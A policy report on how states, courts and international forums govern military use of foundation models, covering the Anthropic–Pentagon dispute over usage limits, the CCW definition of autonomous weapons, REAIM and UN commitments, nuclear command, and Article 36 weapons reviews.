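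Commanders also need to know in advance what their tools will do. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic suggested the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the company's limits. An officer under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

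The argument about uncertainty is weaker against Claude Gov. Its terms were known from the start, the department tested each version, and the company could not switch it off. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit any large language model. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other such models, so removing Anthropic's limits would not make the military's AI predictable.

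Developers know things about their models that a buyer may not. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". An aircraft maker that knows a wing may fail above a certain speed is expected to say so, and this isn't normally seen as taking over military command. But if tests showed that a later version of Claude could select targets reliably, the technical case for the ban on autonomous warfare would disappear. The Pentagon can also run such tests itself, and may know more than Anthropic about battlefield conditions.

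Reliability matters less to the argument about surveillance. A government agency may lawfully hold millions of scattered records that its staff would never have time to assemble into profiles of individual people. A model could assemble them quickly, and a more reliable model would only produce better profiles. The objection is that the law allows too much, and Anthropic has no special authority to decide what the law should allow. It can reasonably decline to sell a tool for this use, as any firm can, but only legislators can set the rule for the whole country.

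### Can a contract work as a norm?

A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so Anthropic's limits don't apply to the models that replaced Claude. Such limits would become a norm only if all the leading developers insisted on them, or if the government adopted them as purchasing terms. The January strategy made "any lawful use" the standard instead.

A supplier has more influence when it is hard to replace. The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude, and the government kept discussing Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, because of its ability to find and fix security flaws. But the Pentagon can reduce this influence by designing its systems to work with any supplier's model, as Wei and Shu (2026) recommend in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. They worry that a company can shape military decisions, even without bad intentions, by building in refusals, changing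 the model or threatening to withdraw it. In their design, every model sends its answers in a common format to state-controlled software, which enforces the rules, keeps the logs and decides which model gets each task.

Wei and Shu proposed this system but didn't build or test it. Keeping several models ready would cost money, and a replacement might perform differently even if its answers came in the same format. Their design never lets a model's output directly trigger an attack, a restriction much like Anthropic's, but here the state would control the rule and could remove it.

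The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier for other suppliers to ask for limits. Before 2026, a company that refused the Pentagon's terms could expect to lose a contract. Now it might also lose sales to other firms for defence work. Anthropic told the California court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the government's measures took effect. Judge Lin cited a brief from 38 AI workers who feared that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology. A very large company may be able to afford the loss; Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul. A start-up that depends on defence contracts would have much less freedom to refuse.

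If Congress wrote the same two limits into law, they would apply whichever supplier's model the Pentagon used. Contracts for "any lawful use" would not need rewriting, because the forbidden uses would no longer be lawful.

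## Would a treaty on autonomous weapons cover foundation models?

A law passed by Congress would bind only the United States. The longest-running attempt to write global rules on military autonomy is the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, governments there agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, but left open whether it will be legally binding. Under the working definition they agreed in September, the instrument would cover a foundation model only if the model were part of a weapon that can identify, select and attack targets by itself. It would not cover Maven as public accounts describe its use in Iran.

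### A convention that works by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The convention has separate protocols for particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Binding rules on autonomous weapons would probably be set out in another protocol, which would apply only to the states that accepted it.

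The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision that all the others want. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes one of the organisation's directors accusing some states of "weaponizing" this rule. But the rule also helps keep the major military powers in the negotiations, and a treaty would most need to cover their weapons.

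Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2014. In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts, open to all of them, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group was to do this "without prejudging its nature", so it could draft the content without settling whether the result would be a treaty or a political declaration. It met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to the next day, possibly because he had stopped the clock that evening so that delegates could finish.

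The elements in the report are not law. Türkiye accepted them on the understanding that they create no new obligations, and France reminded delegates that the group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), a December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets the definition if an operator sets the target's parameters in advance.

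On the last day of the September session, the chair put on record the group's understanding that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition, according to the United Nations' unofficial speech-recognition transcript. The definition therefore depends on what a system can do, regardless of the purpose engineers designed it for. States had proposed definitions based on purpose or primary function, but the group did not adopt them.

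The chair also explained that a person's choice of targets takes a weapon out of the definition only if the attackers have chosen a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a category, and the weapon decides which objects in it to attack, the definition still applies. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 makes almost the same distinction between a particular formation of tanks and a type of tank, so the United States could probably accept the definition without reclassifying many of its weapons.

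States had argued for years over how wide the definition should be. China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States were among those that insisted on keeping the word "lethal", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. France wanted a wide definition, and several delegations pointed out that covering a weapon does not prohibit it, because the prohibitions are elsewhere in the text.

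A weapon can meet the definition with any kind of AI, or with none. A drone that homes in on radar signals with a simple detector meets it, as does one that uses a foundation model to interpret camera images. This helps in regulating a technology that changes every few months, because a state can't escape the definition by replacing one model with another. It also means that the elements don't regulate foundation models as such or place duties on the companies that train them.

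### Three systems under the definition

Suppose an officer launches a drone to search a valley for air-defence radars, and a model on board selects one for the drone to dive into. The definition covers this drone because the officer chose only a category of target and the model selected the specific radar. If the officer had picked out one radar on a screen and the drone had only steered towards it, the definition would probably not cover the drone, because a person would have selected the target.

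A command system is different if its model ranks ten targets, an officer approves three, and pilots then attack those three, because a person intervenes in the selection. The software may also fail to meet the requirement that weapons and other components form one integrated system.

The harder case is a command system that is connected to launchers and has a setting that turns approval off. If the definition depends on capability, the system is arguably covered even if the army says it always leaves approval on, because the system can attack without approval whenever someone changes the setting. States that wanted a narrow definition would probably dispute this. They could also ask when a capability would take too much work to add for the system to count as already having it, which the chair's explanation doesn't settle.

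The third system is an AI agent, a model that plans and carries out tasks through other software. It divides a front line into areas and sends a drone to each. If the drones find and attack targets by themselves, the definition covers them no matter who or what sent them, and the agent is arguably part of the same weapon system. If the drones only film, or a pilot selects every target, the definition covers neither the drones nor the agent.

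| System | Who selects the target? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone searching for a type of target | The onboard model | Yes |
| Command system that proposes targets | An officer | No |
| Command system whose approval step can be switched off | An officer, or the model if approval is off | Arguably, because of its capability |
| Agent sending self-targeting drones to areas | The drones | The drones are, and the agent arguably is |
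| Agent sending piloted drones to areas | The pilots | No |

In the last case, a foundation model could determine which villages armed aircraft fly over, and the instrument would not apply because a pilot selects each target. Deciding where to look for targets can affect civilians as much as choosing between two vehicles on a screen.

### The proposed prohibitions and limits

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, gives its view of the draft that the chair circulated in July. The draft prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its users couldn't anticipate and limit its effects as international humanitarian law requires. It also required tests in realistic and varied conditions, and required the weapon to be predictable, reliable, traceable and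 explainable.

These requirements would affect technologies differently, although the definition does not distinguish between them. Engineers can usually explain why a simple radar detector reacted to a signal. It is much harder to explain why a large neural network ranked one vehicle above another, and a language model's written explanation can be convincing without being correct. A strict reading of "explainable" might exclude current foundation models from target selection, while a log of inputs and outputs might satisfy a loose one.

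The text became weaker in the final week. The chair explains in the United Nations' transcript of the 3 September session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that he removed a paragraph because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which sounded like treaty language. He thought "should" would weaken obligations that states already had. Austria regretted losing the paragraph, which dealt with manufacturing among other things. A rule on manufacturing could stop a weapon before an army has it, rather than depending on the army's restraint as a rule on use does.

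The chair made a smaller change to a paragraph on understanding how a weapon will behave. The revised paragraph requires only that people be able to understand this, because it is difficult to ensure that they actually do. An officer could therefore use a weapon that experts understand well but the officer does not.

The ICRC proposed two more rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or whose target profiles represent people. The second would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army temporarily uses to carry troops. The bus may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes, whereas a warship remains a military object. After the November conference the ICRC was still calling for a ban on systems that directly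 target humans, which suggests that the September text does not contain one.

For foundation models, the report's most serious omission is a rule on modified weapons. France said the report left out legal reviews of modified systems, among other subjects, and the United States said the group had run out of time to agree on when and how states should review modifications. Without such a rule, an army could fine-tune or update the model in a drone and still rely on its legal review of the original version.

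### "Control and human judgment"

Much of the final session was about the chair's decision to change "human judgment and control", the wording in earlier drafts, to "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations transcript of the debate, Israel said the older phrase could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. It argued that people can also exercise judgment when they design the system, plan the mission and decide to activate it. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

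Singapore objected to a proposal that users must be able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. It gave the example of air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds and a person has no time to intervene. The ICRC agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon itself, but said it does require people to control the weapon's effects in a particular attack, for instance by limiting where and for how long it can operate. The draft measures set no maximum area or time.

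Delegates disagreed more sharply about whether these measures were compulsory. The ICRC said all of them were necessary, though their details would vary. Canada did not think states were obliged to take all of them, and Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional. The group ended up requiring control and human judgment, which people may exercise "directly or indirectly". Panama later complained that the report lacked guidance on how to apply this in practice, although Italy thought the report contained concrete measures.

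Indirect control is a weaker safeguard when the weapon contains a foundation model. The designers of a simple detector choose which signals will trigger it, so their judgment shapes its behaviour fairly directly. Developers of a foundation model influence its behaviour through training and have to test it to find out how well they succeeded. Limits on area and time would still work whatever the model does, as long as a person sets them. If an agent assigns the areas, the model is setting one of the limits meant to control it. France also named limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters as a subject for further work.

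### The November conference

The convention's parties hold a review conference every five years. The seventh ran from 16 to 21 November 2026. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating an instrument to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 states supported binding rules within a relatively short time, according to a Reuters report summarised in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

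Russia had set out its position most fully at a preparatory meeting in September, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control and the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

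The United States was more open to detailed work, though its position did not commit it to a treaty. It praised the new definition and asked for a multi-year mandate, more meetings, and subgroups on particular legal and technical questions. It also wanted states to voluntarily exchange information about how they apply existing law to these weapons.

In a short statement at that meeting, China supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and called for a mandate acceptable to everyone. The November press accounts do not list China among the opponents of binding rules, but its call for such a mandate is compatible with almost any result.

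The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations in November would not accept the word "negotiate". The parties settled on "elaborate", which Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports as "develop". The expert group now has two years to produce an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". According to Anews, the ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations.

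The new mandate is a modest advance, since the old group could only formulate elements of an instrument and the next one is supposed to produce the instrument itself. But decisions still require consensus, so any state that blocked the word "negotiate" in 2026 can block a binding protocol in 2028. Austria had warned in September that more deliberation would not resolve the points that divided the group in its last week.

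### Votes in New York and talks elsewhere

The General Assembly doesn't need consensus, so its votes can show what most governments want. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a nonbinding resolution that the ICRC describes as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 states do not belong to it.

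Fewer states offer support as the commitment becomes more specific. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted just over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. Governments can vote for a resolution in New York more easily than they can accept a particular draft on weapons they may want to buy.

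States that want binding rules could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where no opponent would have a veto. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty. Russia said in September that discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive. South Africa, which wants a treaty, also warned against moving the talks, because rival forums might deepen divisions. Panama suggested looking at another possible route, Article 8 of the convention, which covers amendments and new protocols.

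A treaty written elsewhere could define autonomous weapons more broadly, to include software that proposes targets. It would then cover the best-documented military uses of foundation models, but the states whose armed forces use them most would probably not join. Campaigners could still hope that the treaty would stigmatise some practices and influence states that stayed out. This would be harder than it is with landmines, because journalists can photograph a mine but not a target list on a classified network.

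### Should the rules single out AI?

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues (2025) propose a separate category for lethal autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, a distinction they think the existing approach misses. They call their definition behaviour-based because it is meant to pick out systems whose use of modern AI creates new risks, including unexpected escalation, poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings, and weaker human oversight.

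The expert group's definition puts a radar-hunting drone that compares signals with a list in the same class as one that uses a neural network trained on images. Engineers wrote the list, so testers can check each entry and predict most of the first drone's mistakes. The second drone may perform well in the desert and then mistake a snow-covered farm building for a launcher. Under the proposal, only the second would have to meet extra requirements designed for learned models. This seems sensible, because a test that is adequate for the first drone would miss the second one's likely failures.

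The boundary of this special category is hard to draw. Many weapons combine written rules with learned components, and a manufacturer could argue that the rules make the important decisions. "Modern AI" will also mean something different in ten years. An outsider can't see which kind of software a drone contains, but may find some evidence that it attacked without an operator. And if states regulated only this category, older autonomous weapons that can't tell a tank from a tractor would escape regulation.

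The proposal would therefore work better as an addition to the expert group's definition than as a replacement. The group's wording could determine which weapons the instrument covers, and those that contain a learned model could face stricter testing. The combination would still exclude a command system that only proposes targets, because the proposed category is a subset of autonomous weapons.

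### Is existing law enough?

Opponents of a treaty often argue that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. In 2025 the United States questioned whether "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a settled concept. It called the phrase new and said humanitarian law does not require it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It wanted the expert group to spell out the existing rules and the measures that help armies follow them, because states understood terms such as "meaningful human control" differently.

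Existing law reaches further than the proposed instrument. A commander who orders a disproportionate strike breaks the same rule whether the target was identified with a drone's sensor, a language model or a paper map. For decision support, these general rules matter far more than anything the expert group has drafted.

They are hard for outsiders to apply, however. Whether an attack was disproportionate depends on the harm and the military advantage that the commander expected at the time, and armies rarely publish such assessments. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be simpler to apply, because a weapon designed to do so would be illegal before anyone fired it. Austria adds that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. Türkiye, for example, accepted the September text only to the extent of its own obligations, and it is not a party to Additional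 Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks and requires its parties to review new weapons.

The ICRC's strongest argument for new law concerns people who are no longer lawful targets. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender may look to a sensor much like one who is still fighting. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not create a significant risk of killing them unlawfully. Supporters of existing law can reply that attacking people who are no longer lawful targets is already illegal, and that better sensors might one day recognise surrender. But each army would then decide when its own weapon had become good enough, with no agreed test and little chance for anyone else to check.

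## What have states promised about military AI beyond autonomous weapons?

A treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out most of the software in which armed forces now use foundation models. States have addressed some of this software through broader promises about military AI, which cover intelligence analysis, planning and command. The main promises are in a declaration led by the United States, the closing texts of three summits, and several General Assembly resolutions. None is a binding treaty, and neither the declaration nor any of the summit texts mentions generative or general-purpose models.

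### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States presented a draft of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague on 16 February 2023 and announced the first endorsements of the final version that November. Steene and Jenks (2023), in a paper with the same title, explain that the declaration's term "military AI capabilities" covers decision support, intelligence, recruitment and payroll as well as weapons. Steene worked on the declaration as a Pentagon adviser, so this is good evidence of what the drafters meant.

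The endorsing states agreed that they should:

- make sure their armed forces adopt the declaration's principles
- take steps such as legal reviews to keep military AI within international law
- have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences
- minimise unintended bias
- make sure that staff take appropriate care
- let their own defence staff audit the methods, data and documentation
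- train users to understand a system's limits and not to over-trust it
- give each system "explicit, well-defined uses"
- test systems within those uses and throughout their lives
- be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

Steene and Jenks add that the audit measure gives outsiders no right to inspect anything. Endorsers also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but each government decides what is appropriate.

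The measure on well-defined uses is the hardest to apply to a foundation model. According to Steene and Jenks, defining a use clearly makes unintended functions less likely and testing easier. If an army uses a model only to summarise radar reports, it can test the model on old reports whose content its analysts already know. It can't do this for a chatbot portal whose users write award citations one day and an operations order the next. The Pentagon could approve tasks for its portal one at a time, but staff would lose the freedom to try new ones, which is much of the reason for using a general model.

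The declaration had 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023 and 47 later that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. By March 2024 it had 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). That month the State Department hosted a meeting where endorsers planned three working groups.

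The work ended when the Trump administration took office in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The article doesn't mention a formal withdrawal, so the United States may still be an endorser of the declaration, though it no longer promotes it. Some of the declaration's content survives in American policy. Fudan University reports that Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, saw considerable continuity with Biden's approach in how Trump's June 2026 memorandum assigns responsibility for AI within the chain of command.

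### From The Hague to A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. Governments, companies and researchers attend, and the first summit drew about 2,000 delegates, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). Each summit ended with a voluntary text that states could endorse.

| Summit | Endorsing states | United States | China | Human control of nuclear weapons |
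|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not mentioned |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Included |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the close, later 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Not mentioned |

The first figure is from Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) gives the second figure as 60 of the 100 countries present. Horowitz and Kahn counted 35 endorsers at the end of the third summit in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's undated list, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 names.

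The texts became more specific over time. The Hague Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) mostly encouraged states to write national policies and share good practice. It comes closest to discussing foundation models when it notes that AI development takes place "primarily in the civil domain". The signatories concluded that companies should therefore join the discussion, but did not address what should happen when an army and the public use the same model.

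The Seoul text, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), listed decision support for combat operations among the uses that may deserve particular attention, along with cyber and information operations. It also called for measures to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI without undermining fair access to civilian AI. These aims conflict for foundation models, because a government that makes a model widely available to civilians also makes it available to armed groups.

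At A Coruña, REAIM (2026) went further on decision-support systems, the use that matters most here. The endorsers agreed that these systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". They also called for audit trails, incident reporting, and a link between each system and the particular uses for which an army has tested it. The text warns of possible future systems, "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) or even Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)", but does not mention generative models, such as the language models that American analysts were already using.

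Support may have fallen for several reasons. Horowitz and Kahn point to uncertainty about relations with Washington, which made governments wary of signing principles that the great powers might oppose. In Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable with more concrete policies.

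A third explanation is that states had moved on to the United Nations. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) calls this misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI. But governments can prefer one forum to another even when the same two countries run both. UNIDIR facilitated five regional consultations in 2025, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, and many states there wanted governments to deliberate within the UN, according to Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*.

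Participants in the consultations in every region shared concerns about compliance with international law, the role of industry and how to turn principles into procedures. They also worried that armed groups would acquire military AI, that it could make crises escalate, and that civilian products would be used for military purposes. But governments differed widely in expertise, data and infrastructure. For example, a ministry with few AI specialists can endorse a principle about testing without having anyone who can test a commercial model.

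### The General Assembly

In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that governments have less developed positions on the wider subject.

Secretary-General António Guterres published the results in June 2025. States hoped for faster and more accurate intelligence and planning, but feared that AI would shorten the time for targeting decisions and weaken human control. Many wanted rules based on how armies use AI rather than on the technology itself. Such rules would not need rewriting for every new kind of model. But they work only if someone can establish how the AI is used, and for a foundation model, usually only someone inside the armed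 forces can do so. Guterres recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI, open to all states.

The Assembly took a smaller step with Resolution 80/58 of 1 December 2025, which provided for three days of informal exchanges. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution but voted against this one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The American delegation said the text risked creating "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. China neither opposed it nor abstained. The wide margin suggests that a lack of interest in the subject was not the reason so few states endorsed the outcome at A Coruña two months later.

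The exchanges took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026 and were the first of their kind held under the UN, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Delegates could discuss proposals and next steps but had no mandate to draft rules. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, was to write a factual summary for that autumn's General Assembly session. Just Security had expected the meeting to prepare the way for a formal working group, but news searches up to early December 2026 found no decision to create one.

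The UN deals with civilian AI separately. In 2025 the General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and Bruun and colleagues note that it limited both to non-military uses. The panel could therefore study why a language model invents details when it summarises hospital records, and an army could learn from the findings, but the panel could not examine the same fault in a report on a possible target.

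### Nuclear command

The narrowest commitments concern nuclear weapons. Most rest on the idea that a person must stay "in the loop", according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025). In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep people in control of all actions critical to nuclear decisions.

The United States put similar language in the February 2023 draft of the Political Declaration, but the final version doesn't contain it. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* quotes the draft language. The Seoul text includes the language again, and according to Just Security, this was China's main reason for not endorsing the text.

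Two months later, in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people, rather than AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to RSIS (2025). China may have found this easier to accept than the Seoul text because it covers only the decision. The Seoul text covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions, which could include collecting and sorting warnings of an attack.

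Suppose a model screens 10,000 sensor signals in a night, discards 9,990 as harmless and summarises the other ten for an officer, who reports to the president. If the model mistakes a satellite launch for a missile, the officer may discover the error by checking another sensor. But if it discards the signal from a real missile, the officer sees nothing to check. The system is compatible with the Lima statement in both cases because a person still makes the decision.

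The Seoul text doesn't settle which actions count as critical, so it is unclear whether it allows a model to filter the signals that an officer reports to the president. One could argue that the filter is critical because it determines what the president hears. A government could reply that the critical action is the officer's report, which a person makes. A more useful promise would describe what people must be able to see, such as the discarded signals and the readings of a second sensor that doesn't depend on the model.

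American law leaves much the same gap. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That policy applies after the president has decided, so it doesn't cover a filter used before the decision. The Senate committee's fiscal 2027 bill would ban AI from launching nuclear weapons, but that wouldn't cover the filter either.

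In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those with AI. Mexico proposed the resolution, which passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations record. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the nine that voted against. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

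| Commitment | What people must control | A model that filters warning data |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Allowed |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision | Allowed |
| France, UK and US, 2022, and Seoul text, 2024 | Actions critical to the decision | Disputable |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23 | The command, control and communications systems | Allowed if people control and oversee it |

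France, the United Kingdom and the United States had voted against something close to their own 2022 promise. RSIS attributes such votes to nuclear powers' reluctance to let others set conditions on their arsenals. The three states may also have objected to the wider wording. The votes suggest that these governments want to interpret "human control" for themselves, but don't show that any of them intends to let a machine decide on nuclear use. The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body set up by the first summit, had recommended a binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use, but states left this out of the A Coruña text.

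### How could promises change conduct without sanctions?

These promises could affect what a state's armed forces do, even though no court can punish the state for breaking them. Officers need procedures for testing a system or investigating a failure, and a government without its own can adopt another's. The Political Declaration partly worked this way. Steene and Jenks trace its measure on bias to an existing Pentagon principle, and give the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 as an example of the oversight it calls for. The United States was therefore asking other states to adopt practices already in its own written policies, so its own compliance would be weak evidence of the declaration's influence.

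UNIDIR's consultations provide the most direct evidence of change. Governments reported that since 2024 they had written or revised strategies for military AI and found good practices in procurement and legal review. Afina attributes this partly to the "catalytic effect" of regional dialogue. But the governments were describing their own progress, at meetings that the summit hosts had convened and UNIDIR had run. They also had other reasons to write policies, since their forces were buying AI. India, for example, has its own framework but is not on the list of A Coruña endorsers. A better test would compare endorsers with similar states that didn't endorse, but nobody appears to have done this.

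Written policies may not change what engineers and officers do. In 2023, the United States endorsed testing military AI systems throughout their lives, but a 2026 congressional audit found Pentagon officials who didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment.

Procurement is a more promising route because it can turn a voluntary promise into a supplier's legal duty. The A Coruña endorsers agreed to promote testing requirements in their purchasing rules. If twenty defence ministries asked for the same evidence about a model's errors, the developer could prepare it once, and a small ministry would get information it could not have obtained alone. The developer might still refuse if these ministries bought little. The Pentagon, the customer with the most influence, has focused on removing the limits suppliers set on how their models are used.

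Reputation matters only when others can see what a state does and care about it. The United States changed its position entirely in public, but that didn't stop it from voting against resolution 80/58, and it faced no obvious penalty. A government that breaks a promise about decision support on a classified network risks even less, since few people would find out. The endorsers of the Hague text, including the United States, also called on companies to "support and promote the responsible use of AI in the military domain". Three years later, that call did not protect Anthropic when it insisted on two limits.

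Horowitz and Kahn think middle powers should continue the summits without waiting for the United States or China, and use them to share practical knowledge. This seems realistic, since armies want reliable systems and can learn from one another's mistakes without accepting new restrictions. It would help less in a crisis between the great powers, because they would have to talk to each other.

The A Coruña text suggests that states consider "crisis-communication arrangements". If a model misread a naval exercise as preparation for an attack, a call between commanders might correct the mistake before anyone fired. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced an AI-incident channel with China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement the next day used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. Public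 reports found by early December 2026 did not establish whether either arrangement covers military use. A channel limited to civilian incidents could carry a warning about a fault in a model that armies also use, but the two governments would have no agreed duty to report a fault that first appeared in a targeting system.

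## Do human approval and testing rules work for these models?

Most rules and promises on military AI depend on armed forces testing a system and checking its legality before they use it, and on a person approving what it proposes before anyone acts. States developed these safeguards for equipment that stays much the same after delivery. A foundation model may change every month, give different answers to the same question, and attempt tasks that nobody tested. The safeguards can still work if armed forces limit the model to named tasks, retest each version, and give the approving officer the means to disagree, but they work poorly for a general chatbot that staff can use for anything.

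### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. A state that buys a finished system from abroad must therefore review it too. The company that trained the model has no duty under the article, although the reviewers may need its test results.

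The protocol lets each state decide which officials carry out the review and which tests they run. States don't have to publish the results, and no international body checks them. The United States, Israel and India are not parties, though American policy, including Directive 3000.09, also requires legal reviews.

The lawyers depend on facts from testers. For an artillery shell, testers measure how far it lands from the aiming point, and the lawyers judge whether troops can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. For a model that ranks targets, the lawyers would need to know how often it lists a civilian building as a military one, in what surroundings this happens, and whether an officer is likely to notice.

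Soldiers can use any rifle unlawfully, so a weapons review focuses on how an army expects to use the weapon. However, a general-purpose chatbot has no single expected use.

### Is a planning model a "means or method of warfare"?

The protocol doesn't define these terms. Lawyers usually take "means" to be weapons and other equipment used in fighting, and "methods" to be how forces use them. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, finds no international consensus on the legal status of language models in armed conflict.

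On a narrow reading of the legal review requirement, a planning model needs no review because it harms nobody by itself. If it did need review, maps and spreadsheets might too, and lawyers would have to review most of the software in a headquarters. On a wider reading, an army that used to pick targets through weeks of staff work, and now has officers approve hundreds of suggestions a day, has adopted a new method of warfare even if its missiles are the same.

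The wider reading is more convincing for models that propose targets, recommend weapons or estimate civilian harm, because the law on attacks governs these judgements. It is much less convincing for translation or ordering spare parts. Intelligence summaries are harder to classify, since a summary that leaves out a school can lead to the same mistake as a bad target list.

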